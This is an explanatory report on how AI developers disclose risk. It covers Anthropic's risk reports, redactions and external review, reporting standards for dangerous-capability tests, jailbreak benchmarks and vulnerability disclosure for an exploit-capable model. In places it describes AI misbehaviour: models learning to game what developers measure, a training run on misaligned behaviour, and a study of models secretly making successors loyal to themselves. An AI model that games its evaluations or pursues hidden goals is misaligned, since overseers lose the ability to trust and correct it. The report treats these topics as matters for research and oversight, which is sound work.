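A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the change. Anthropic would compare the new pace with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations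 of models without significant help from AI.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally improved models by a factor of 9 in a year, doubled progress would improve them by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18.

In July Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would have been without them. It reasoned that the trend might then continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI progress starts to accelerate itself. This is a defensible definition of runaway progress, but it seems odd to use it to decide when a report needs an outside reader. If a biologically dangerous model couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic could redact most of its analysis of that model, and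 the policy wouldn't require anyone outside the company to review it.

The threshold is also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier version of the threshold and concluded that the model fell short. But it admitted that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore has to make a difficult, subjective judgement about whether it must submit to review.

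Anthropic has less control over the other condition for external review, which is that the report is significantly redacted. A report meets this condition if the missing text matters so much that someone reading only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can make that finding, so an executive who wanted to avoid scrutiny couldn't block it alone. But all four are part of the company's own governance, and the finding has no effect on external review unless Anthropic has also concluded that a model is highly capable.

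Anthropic's main answer to the concern that it judges its own redactions is that its staff will notice a misleading one. Keeping two hundred people quiet would be hard, and the policy lets them report a breach anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. This deters redactions that hide something scandalous. It probably does less to deter redactions that only make the company's argument look tidier than it is, because employees may share the argument's assumptions and few people report a colleague over a matter of emphasis. The section on rules for evaluators and staff covers what employees may say outside the company.

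The trust can also ask for an external review, whatever the model's abilities and however little is missing. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with a veto over the choice of reviewers. On paper this closes the gap, because the trust can demand a review even if management thinks none is due. But it may choose a private review, from which the public learns nothing directly. The trust's independence is also limited. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for a share sale as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

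The strongest protection is probably the reviewers' freedom to publish. They can criticise the report and Anthropic's handling of the review, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture. In a full review, Anthropic can withhold text from them only when it must do so to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The policy also bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there, and Anthropic should not choose an organisation that depends entirely on AI companies for its income and reputation.

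Anthropic's policy also asks reviewers to state whether any redaction is material to a disagreement they have with the report, which they can do without revealing what was redacted. Readers could then learn, for example, that a reviewer thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic does because of a passage the public can't see. This avoids much of the conflict between keeping details secret and having the report's claims checked, but only if the report has a reviewer.

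In practice, Anthropic has allowed more review than the policy requires. It showed METR and an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, all the redacted text in the 2025 pilot report and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, followed by an updated version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as its update had anticipated, and promised to review it again if other changes affected its opinion. Anthropic seems to have sought this review voluntarily, since it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the relevant threshold.

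METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows some of what a reviewer gains from access. The reviewers also drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report they examined then, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark which of its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, so readers know which ones they are taking on trust.

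For now, an external review can correct the public record and influence the next report, but it may also come too late to affect the decisions justified in the current one. In a full review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The February report had been public for more than two months when METR's post appeared in May. Anthropic says it will try to get external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

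### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz gives its coverage date as 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. The February report had to cover every model that was public when it was published, but Anthropic relaxed that rule because last-minute updates made thorough work difficult. As a result, a report can be a month out of date on the day it appears. Mowshowitz wrote that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like "quite a while".

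The rule on disclosing redactions was also new. Anthropic's report describes this change and one on coverage dates in separate sections. The report also covers two models that Anthropic did not sell to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's report discusses two models, which it calls Model 1 and Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the company's best released model, but the improvement is smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a broader index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

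The policy may not have required this disclosure. An internal model has to appear in a report only if its risks could significantly exceed those in an earlier report, or if it does large-scale autonomous research. A "somewhat more capable" model might not meet the first condition. But Anthropic can include other models voluntarily, and the public is better off for knowing about Model 2. Without the report, outsiders would have judged the state of the technology by Mythos 5 and been slightly out of date without realising it.

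Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model. The disclosure is a small idea hazard, since competitors now know that a better model exists, but almost nothing about how to build it. Outsiders also have to guess why Anthropic is not releasing it, and the possible reasons have very different implications for safety. Mowshowitz thought that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers move faster.

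The report also contained unwelcome news. Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical about risk reports, changed his mind partly because this one disclosed mistakes he thought Anthropic could have kept quiet, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Some disclosures of this kind may be required by the duty to report changes in safeguards. Even so, a company using its discretion only to protect its image would probably have left them out.

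This is evidence that the process can produce candour, but it doesn't replace an outside check. When Mowshowitz wrote, the trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and he thought it should at least request one for the next report. Anthropic did publish Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the review raised one of his own concerns, that models may learn to do well on whatever the company measures. This criticism is useful, but a review by one of the company's own models is hardly independent.

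He also complained more generally about thresholds. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expected Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He equally expected them to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold it had technically missed. On this view, readers learn more from a company's behaviour than from the wording of its policy. This approach works as long as the company's judgement is good, but outsiders are still trying to find out whether it is.

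### Why the rules keep changing

Anthropic has changed its policy often, and five versions took effect in less than five months of 2026. It keeps the old versions online, usually with the changes marked, so readers can trace how the company introduced each rule on publication.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes bearing on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
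| 2.0 | October 2024 | Reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | New capability thresholds; narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request external review and must approve reviewers |
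| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised rules for analyses of single models; new biological threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Coverage dates; disclosure of each redaction; complete report for at least 200 staff |

Several of these revisions made the company more accountable, most clearly the trust's new power, while others gave it more discretion. Anthropic reworded the automated-research threshold in both April and July. Each rewording also affected when external review is compulsory, because the threshold determines which models count as highly capable. Outsiders can read the new text but have no say in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

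Version 3.0 was the largest change and remains the most controversial. Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

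Anthropic's defence is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It has also retained some conditional promises. For instance, if it clearly has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.

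Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, doubts Anthropic partly because its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop alone when safety can't be assured. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and producing extensive reports and system cards. In an earlier commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that a policy built on flexibility and "strong arguments", which the company can change at any time, depends on trust. But he counted the periodic risk reports among the soft commitments that seemed to matter most.

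Both sides therefore rely heavily on the reports. Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle compare a model with a threshold and ask whether Anthropic had put the promised safeguards in place. Under the new one, the outsider has to judge an argument, which is harder and depends more on how much of the evidence is public. Anthropic may well be right that flexibility is safer than a fixed promise, since some early thresholds aged badly. But its case would be more convincing if every risk report came with external review, without waiting for a model that could replace the company's own researchers.

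### Other companies' rules

Other companies' frameworks have tended to cover publication much more briefly. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk it tracks and its reasons for deploying a model, but only for major deployments. It could redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 similarly committed the company to publishing information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification, while taking care over information hazards and commercial secrets.

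Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focused on informing governments. The company would aim to notify the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of the framework's capability thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed redactions to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property, but qualified outside testers or government agencies could see unredacted versions.

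These clauses mostly require disclosure when a model is released or poses a serious danger, so a company can go a long time without mentioning a model it keeps internal. Anthropic goes further, with a regular disclosure cycle and a rule on internal models. OpenAI's promise to explain why it deployed a model is also useful, but a system card published at release describes a decision the company has already made. How reliably companies have produced these documents is a separate question, and some laws now impose additional duties.

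In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Such scores depend on the choice of criteria, and they measure what companies have committed to in writing more than how safely they behave, since a framework can lose marks for leaving out something the company does anyway.

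One of the study's criticisms was that companies don't set their redaction criteria in advance. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by naming four reasons for redacting and agreeing to disclose each redaction. But the list is open-ended, and it doesn't specify how dangerous or commercially valuable a passage must be before Anthropic can redact it. A stricter rule could state, before anyone drafts a report, which kinds of evidence will always be public, such as the overall result of each dangerous-capability evaluation, and which will go only to outside reviewers. Anthropic would then have to justify any exception to a standard it had set before seeing the evidence.

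## How much detail of a test can be made public?

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that helped fund the Boston trial, has drafted a rule of this sort for tests of biological ability. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the parts of an evaluation into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. The tiers reflect the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

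### The Forum's three tiers

| Audience | What it should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the methods; full methods for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; outline of how evaluators enhanced the model\* |
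| Private parties | Specific vulnerabilities of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks an item that may move to another tier depending on the result. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where AI would help them. Trusted networks include government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers. The private tier is for whoever has to guard against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government.

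The Forum advises authors to share something more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. Evaluators may share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

The Forum's experts disagreed most clearly about enhancements, which are the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Many wanted evaluators to publish these, because a low score means little if nobody tried hard to raise it. Others worried that publishing them would show attackers how to do the same. The Forum found too little agreement to put enhancements in the public tier, but it suggests a public report could give the hours spent on them or general principles, such as letting the model use tools.

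It also gives commercial reasons for some restrictions, saying that training data should stay private partly because of possible misuse and partly because of "proprietary concerns". Readers therefore can't tell which reason applies, as with Anthropic's redactions.

### What a reader needs

The Forum's tiers are mainly about what might be dangerous to publish, whereas a reporting standard called STREAM starts from what an outsider needs to judge a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for describing a chemical or biological benchmark in a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

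Some system cards have left out basic facts about the tests they report. Companies have also sometimes changed a published test before using it. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions. This probably made it a better test, but readers can follow such a change only if the company documents it well.

Three of the criteria cover the link between the test and a threat, nine cover how the evaluators built and graded the test, and three cover elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Three more cover the model's scores, five cover the comparison with human performance (or the reason for not having one), and the last five cover the company's conclusions. Under the last five, the company should say what evidence would have changed its mind and whether it registered this in advance. It should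 also report any notable disagreement among its staff and how long they had to consider the results before release.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report scores 1 if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets the minimum but lacks important information, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. For statistical uncertainty, for instance, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and a full score also requires stating how many times the evaluators ran the test. Some criteria are alternatives, because a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by another model. Of the 28 criteria, 23 apply to a test with human graders and a human comparison group.

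McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion, though they award half marks to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a company could score perfectly by fully describing a badly designed test, and a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe.

A company can leave a hazardous detail out of its report without losing marks if it states there that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as UK AISI, and that party then provides an attestation. This way, readers don't have to rely on the company's word alone.

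How much they gain depends on what the outsider is willing to confirm. "We received the prompts" is much weaker than "we read the prompts and think this was a serious attempt". If a company cannot show that its elicitation was rigorous without revealing sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an attestation that it was rigorous. For methods of getting round a model's safeguards, they require only that the company has shared the details with at least one third party.

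### A test about yeast

An invented example shows how the two schemes fit together. Suppose a company writes 60 short-answer questions about failed experiments to test whether its model can advise a beginner as well as a trained biologist can. In one question, a student mixes yeast, sugar and warm water in a bottle and stretches a balloon over the neck, but the balloon is still flat an hour later. A good answer would suggest that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast, or that air is leaking at the neck.

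The company's engineers spend 80 hours refining prompts, give the model a search tool and train it further on a collection of laboratory notes. The model scores 71%, while twelve biology graduates average 58%. Nothing in this test is dangerous, but suppose the company treats it as sensitive and publishes only what the Forum puts in the public tier.

| Part of the test | Forum's tier | STREAM mark |
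|---|---|---|
| The yeast question, with an answer and a note that it is typical | Public | 1 |
| The number of questions, all of which the model answered | Public | 1 |
| The model's average score, with a reason for using the average | Public | 1 |
| The threat model | Outline public, full version for trusted networks | 0.5 |
| Prompts, settings, tools and extra training | Hours and general principles public, the rest for trusted networks or private | 0 |
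| How long staff had to consider the results | Not mentioned | 0 |
| The other 59 questions | Private | Not required |

STREAM requires a company to publish only one example from its question set. If that example contains dangerous information, the company can redact most of it, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

The marking criteria and the Forum's guidance conflict mildly over the threat model. For half marks, the company has to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would help, which a short outline can probably do safely. Full marks also require a brief argument that the test measures that ability well, but the Forum reserves detailed interpretation of this kind for trusted networks.

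The schemes differ most on elicitation. To earn even half marks, the company must describe how it prompted the model and how it generated and selected the answers. Full marks also require it to describe the laboratory notes, but the Forum keeps the details of training data private. Readers have good reason to want this information. If the model scored 71% on a first casual attempt, a determined user might get much more out of it, whereas there may be less left to find if that score took 80 hours of expert work.

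Third-party attestation can resolve most of this conflict. The company could send its prompts and laboratory notes to UK AISI, which would confirm publicly that the elicitation was thorough. The company would then earn full marks on the criterion without making any prompts public. The Forum already allows companies to share such material with governments where appropriate. It could also ask those governments to publish their assessments, which it doesn't do now.

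The zero for timing has a different cause. Nothing prompts the company to report how long its staff had to consider the results. The Forum's tiers don't prevent it from saying whether they had two days or two weeks, and doing so wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Much of what is missing from system cards is probably missing for the same reason, so information hazards can't justify leaving it out.

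### Whether silence gives away the result

Eight of the Forum's eighteen items carry an asterisk, so how much a company publishes can depend on what it found. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness about every item when a company makes an "inability" claim, that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that the details are less hazardous when evaluators found no such ability, and that outsiders need to check a claim that may be used to justify a release. But if a model has crossed a capability threshold, the researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

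The need for checking is the stronger of these two reasons. Details of a test that found nothing could still be harmful, because prompts and tools that got no dangerous help from this year's model might get it from next year's. But a claim that a model lacks a capability is only as reliable as the effort to elicit that capability, so elicitation is the part of the test that someone outside the company most needs to be able to examine.

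If the amount of detail a company publishes depends on the result, readers can also infer something about the result from what is missing. Suppose that one model in five crosses a threshold, and that a company publishes full details for 90% of the models that fall short but only 10% of those that cross. Out of 100 models, 26 will lack full details, and 18 of those will have crossed the threshold. A reader who sees that full details are missing should therefore raise the probability of a dangerous result from 20% to about 69%.

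Withholding details can hint at a test's result, but this matters less if the company also announces the overall level of risk, as the Forum suggests, because the main result is then public. Smaller facts are more likely to leak this way. The Forum says that evaluators may want to withhold the specific branch of biology, depending on the results. If a company named the branch in four reports and wrote only "biology" in the fifth, a careful reader would know that the test had found something and might guess which branch it involved.

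The obvious remedy is for the company to decide before the test what it will publish, whatever the result. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that a company tell a third party in advance which scores would change its conclusion. Under a fixed rule, the company will sometimes withhold a harmless detail or publish one it would rather have kept back. That seems acceptable for broad facts, such as the field and the overall result. Prompts and sample tasks vary much more in how dangerous they are, so the company probably has to see the results before deciding whether to publish those.

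### Who decides, and for how long

Neither the Forum nor McCaslin and colleagues say who inside a company or research group should make these decisions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, worries that without a procedure, an exception for information hazards will become a pretext for selective secrecy. Navaie proposes a committee for every decision to restrict research material.

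The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside subject expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For a claim used to justify deployment or a governance decision, a standing body that keeps minutes would decide, much as research ethics boards do for studies on people.

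Before restricting anything, the members would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. They would also choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. If any answer were missing, the members would have a reason to refuse the restriction.

A public log would then list the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the re-evaluation date and the names of the committee members. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough or the re-evaluation date had passed. A new committee would hear the appeal, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision.

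The re-evaluation date is the most useful part of the proposal. Dangerous details often become less dangerous, for instance when a developer retires the model or the technique becomes widely known, but without a date nobody has to check whether a redaction is still needed. Anthropic now discloses each redaction in its risk reports, but doesn't give readers a date on which to ask whether the reason for it still holds.

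Appeals seem harder to make work, because a challenger who knows only that a committee withheld "prompts" can hardly argue that they are harmless. The log could also create a small attention hazard by revealing that a particular group holds something dangerous. Navaie considers a basic entry safe, which is probably true for broad categories such as "evaluation prompts" but less so for a narrow field with few researchers.

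The procedure also applies only to decisions to restrict. A researcher can publish a hazardous result without convening a committee, even though the unilateralist's curse makes mistaken publication more likely. If restricting a result requires recruiting an outside expert and signing a public log, while publishing it takes no extra work, some researchers will publish results they would otherwise have withheld.

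Navaie describes four levels of disclosure: fully public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. Under controlled access, often called managed access, the holder of sensitive material shares it with vetted people who agree to conditions on its use. Recipients might be researchers trying to replicate a result or red-teamers trying to break it. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish their trial plans and records of side effects but keep their manufacturing process secret.

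Managed access works only if somebody uses it. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%, but outside checking is evidently not routine. The committee procedure has had even less testing. It belongs to a wider code that Navaie calls a proposal that still needs validation, and a trial on eight published papers tested only whether people could apply the code's scoring system.

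### When models learn from the tests

Another concern is that published tests and discussions of how AI systems misbehave can end up in the huge collections of internet text that developers use to train language models.

Benchmark contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model may do well because it has already seen them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this can make a model look more capable than it is, which leads to a false alarm. In a test of safeguards, it can make a model look safer than it is, which is more worrying. A model trained to refuse the test's particular prompts may still comply with slightly different ones.

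Some benchmarks include a canary string, a long sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it has probably seen the test. This method works only if developers filter their data, and it fails when someone copies the questions without the string, as a news article or forum post easily might.

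Keeping the questions private is a stronger protection, and Gray Swan chose it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, also recommends keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers are less able to game them. Secrecy therefore serves a purpose even when a test contains nothing an attacker could use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

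The industry and research consortium MLCommons published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues) in October 2026. The benchmark measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards. Publishing the jailbreaks could help attackers, and developers could also train against them and raise their scores without making their systems any more robust.

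MLCommons publishes its classification of attacks, its scoring rules and the measured error rate of its automated judge. It gives each system an overall grade, but reports results for particular hazards and types of attack only as averages across all eight systems. It withholds the prompts, the code and the specific attacks it used. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues describe only one review, in which a member organisation examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks, so this access doesn't yet provide much of an independent check.

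They also explain that they withhold each system's results for particular hazards partly because of the danger, and partly because the automated judge still makes more errors than they are aiming for. They don't think results this sensitive should appear without a margin of error, and they plan to publish most of them once they can calculate one. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect to publish only averages across systems. They scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely, but they expect to publish each system's results for it in future because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Few publishers distinguish so clearly between results that are too dangerous to publish and results that are not accurate enough, and readers can use this distinction to see which results to expect later.

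### Can writing about misbehaviour cause it?

A more speculative worry is that a model might learn to behave badly from training on text about AI systems that do. If most of the text about AI describes deception and attempts to seize power, a model that developers tell to act as an AI assistant might treat that as the expected behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is strong, every published account of a misbehaving model does some harm, even if no human attacker uses it.

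Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by comparing four models whose training data differed in its AI content. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines. The other two used ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

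The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. One set of questions used situations covered in the artificial documents. A second set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents and tested whether any effect would spread to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

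| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding about 7.4 million documents with bad examples had a surprisingly small effect. The rate rose by six percentage points in the situations the documents described and did not rise in the others. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

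Developers don't release models in this raw state, so the researchers gave all four the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, but they also report that adding such documents in other ways caused a lasting increase in it.

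The result from removing discussion of AI is the best evidence that existing writing does some harm. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the main training data, including a great deal of text unrelated to safety research, so the experiment can't show how much of the 14-point difference comes from system cards and research papers and how much from science fiction. A model trained on little text about AI may also answer questions about AI differently for reasons unrelated to its values.

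All of these figures call for caution for other reasons too. The models were far smaller than frontier models, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The researchers trained only one model on each kind of data, so the error bars reflect changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

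Even taken at face value, the experiment is a weak reason to keep quiet about misbehaviour. One more report would add very little to the training data, and millions of extra documents had little effect. Developers have much more influence than authors because they choose the training data. In this experiment, adding good examples only in the last 10% of initial training gave most of the benefit, and lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by no more than four percentage points. An author who is still worried can include a canary string in the published account, so that developers can decide whether to train on it.

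## What should be disclosed when a model can break into software?

Computer security had rules for disclosing dangerous findings long before language models could make such findings. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works much the same way when a model finds a flaw, but it gives the model's developer less guidance on what to do about a model that can keep finding more.

### From private report to publication

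Whoever finds a flaw first reports it privately to the company that sells the program or, for open-source software, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. The company or maintainers then confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write a patch and release it to users. The finder sets a deadline for this work and publishes the details afterwards. Without a deadline, a company could ignore an embarrassing flaw for years while its customers remained exposed.

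The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until late 2026, a company had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the patch. For example, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If the company missed the deadline, the team published without the 30-day wait, although it could grant 14 more days if a patch was nearly ready (Google Project Zero, 2019).

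In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try alerting the public to flaws much sooner. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the company and product and give the deadline, but reveal nothing else about the flaw. Businesses that rely on the product can then prepare for a patch, but attackers also learn where to look. This is a bigger concern now that a model can search a program with little effort.

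### An ability has no patch

Fixing a flaw in a program leaves a model able to find the next one, and no patch can remove that ability. Retraining the model to be worse at finding flaws would probably make it worse at fixing them too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes Mythos Preview's skill at both patching and exploiting flaws to the same general improvements in coding and reasoning.

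The developer can still decide who uses the model and block harmful requests. It can also give defenders a head start, so they can fix as much software as possible before other companies build something similar. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale.

Defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the programme's launch partners, and also admitted other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

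On the same day, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published a long technical account. They reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In a test on known Firefox flaws, the company's previous model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox as people use it.

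They also published their costs, an outline of their method and details of several flaws that maintainers had fixed, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. For some flaws that were already public, they described the exploits step by step. This is the most debatable part of what they published, because many users install patches late. They warned that models can now build an exploit from little more than the public record of a patch. The step-by-step descriptions therefore added little for attackers with a capable model, but they may have helped attackers without one.

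More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and usually the name of the program. Carlini and colleagues accept that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's original terms also required its partners to keep findings inside the programme, and Anthropic did not let them share findings and tools more widely until May. Anthropic said the partners had requested the confidentiality, Tech Brew reported. Even so, the terms restricted the people best placed to confirm or dispute Anthropic's account.

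### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic used cryptographic hashes to let people check some of its claims later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to make two different files that produce the same string.

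Suppose a researcher makes a cryptographic commitment on 7 April by saving a description of a flaw in a file, running the file through a hash function and publishing the resulting 56 characters. Attackers can't recover the description from those characters. In July, after the maintainer has released a patch, the researcher publishes the file. Anyone can then run it through the same function, and if the 56 characters match, the researcher must have had that exact file in April.

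Publishing a file's hash does not keep the file secret if outsiders can guess what it contains. If the file held only the name of one of a hundred popular programs, an attacker could hash all hundred names and look for a match. Anthropic's files contain long technical descriptions, which nobody is likely to guess word for word.

Outsiders can't judge a file's quality from its commitment until the file is public. Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could even be empty. They promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. A company could still publish hundreds of hashes and later reveal only the files that made it look good. To limit this, Anthropic keeps a public ledger and, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), never removes a hash from it. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry remains, so outsiders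 can count the withdrawals, but it doesn't include the reason.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and its date. The severity rating appears once Anthropic has sent the report. The program's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. This gives attackers less information than Project Zero's early notices do. Evaluators in other fields could also use commitments, for example to fix the score at which they would call a model dangerous before they run the test. They would need to add random text to the file they hash, because a score alone is easy to guess.

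### More flaws than people can repair

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
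| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without independent review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The true number of patches may also be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

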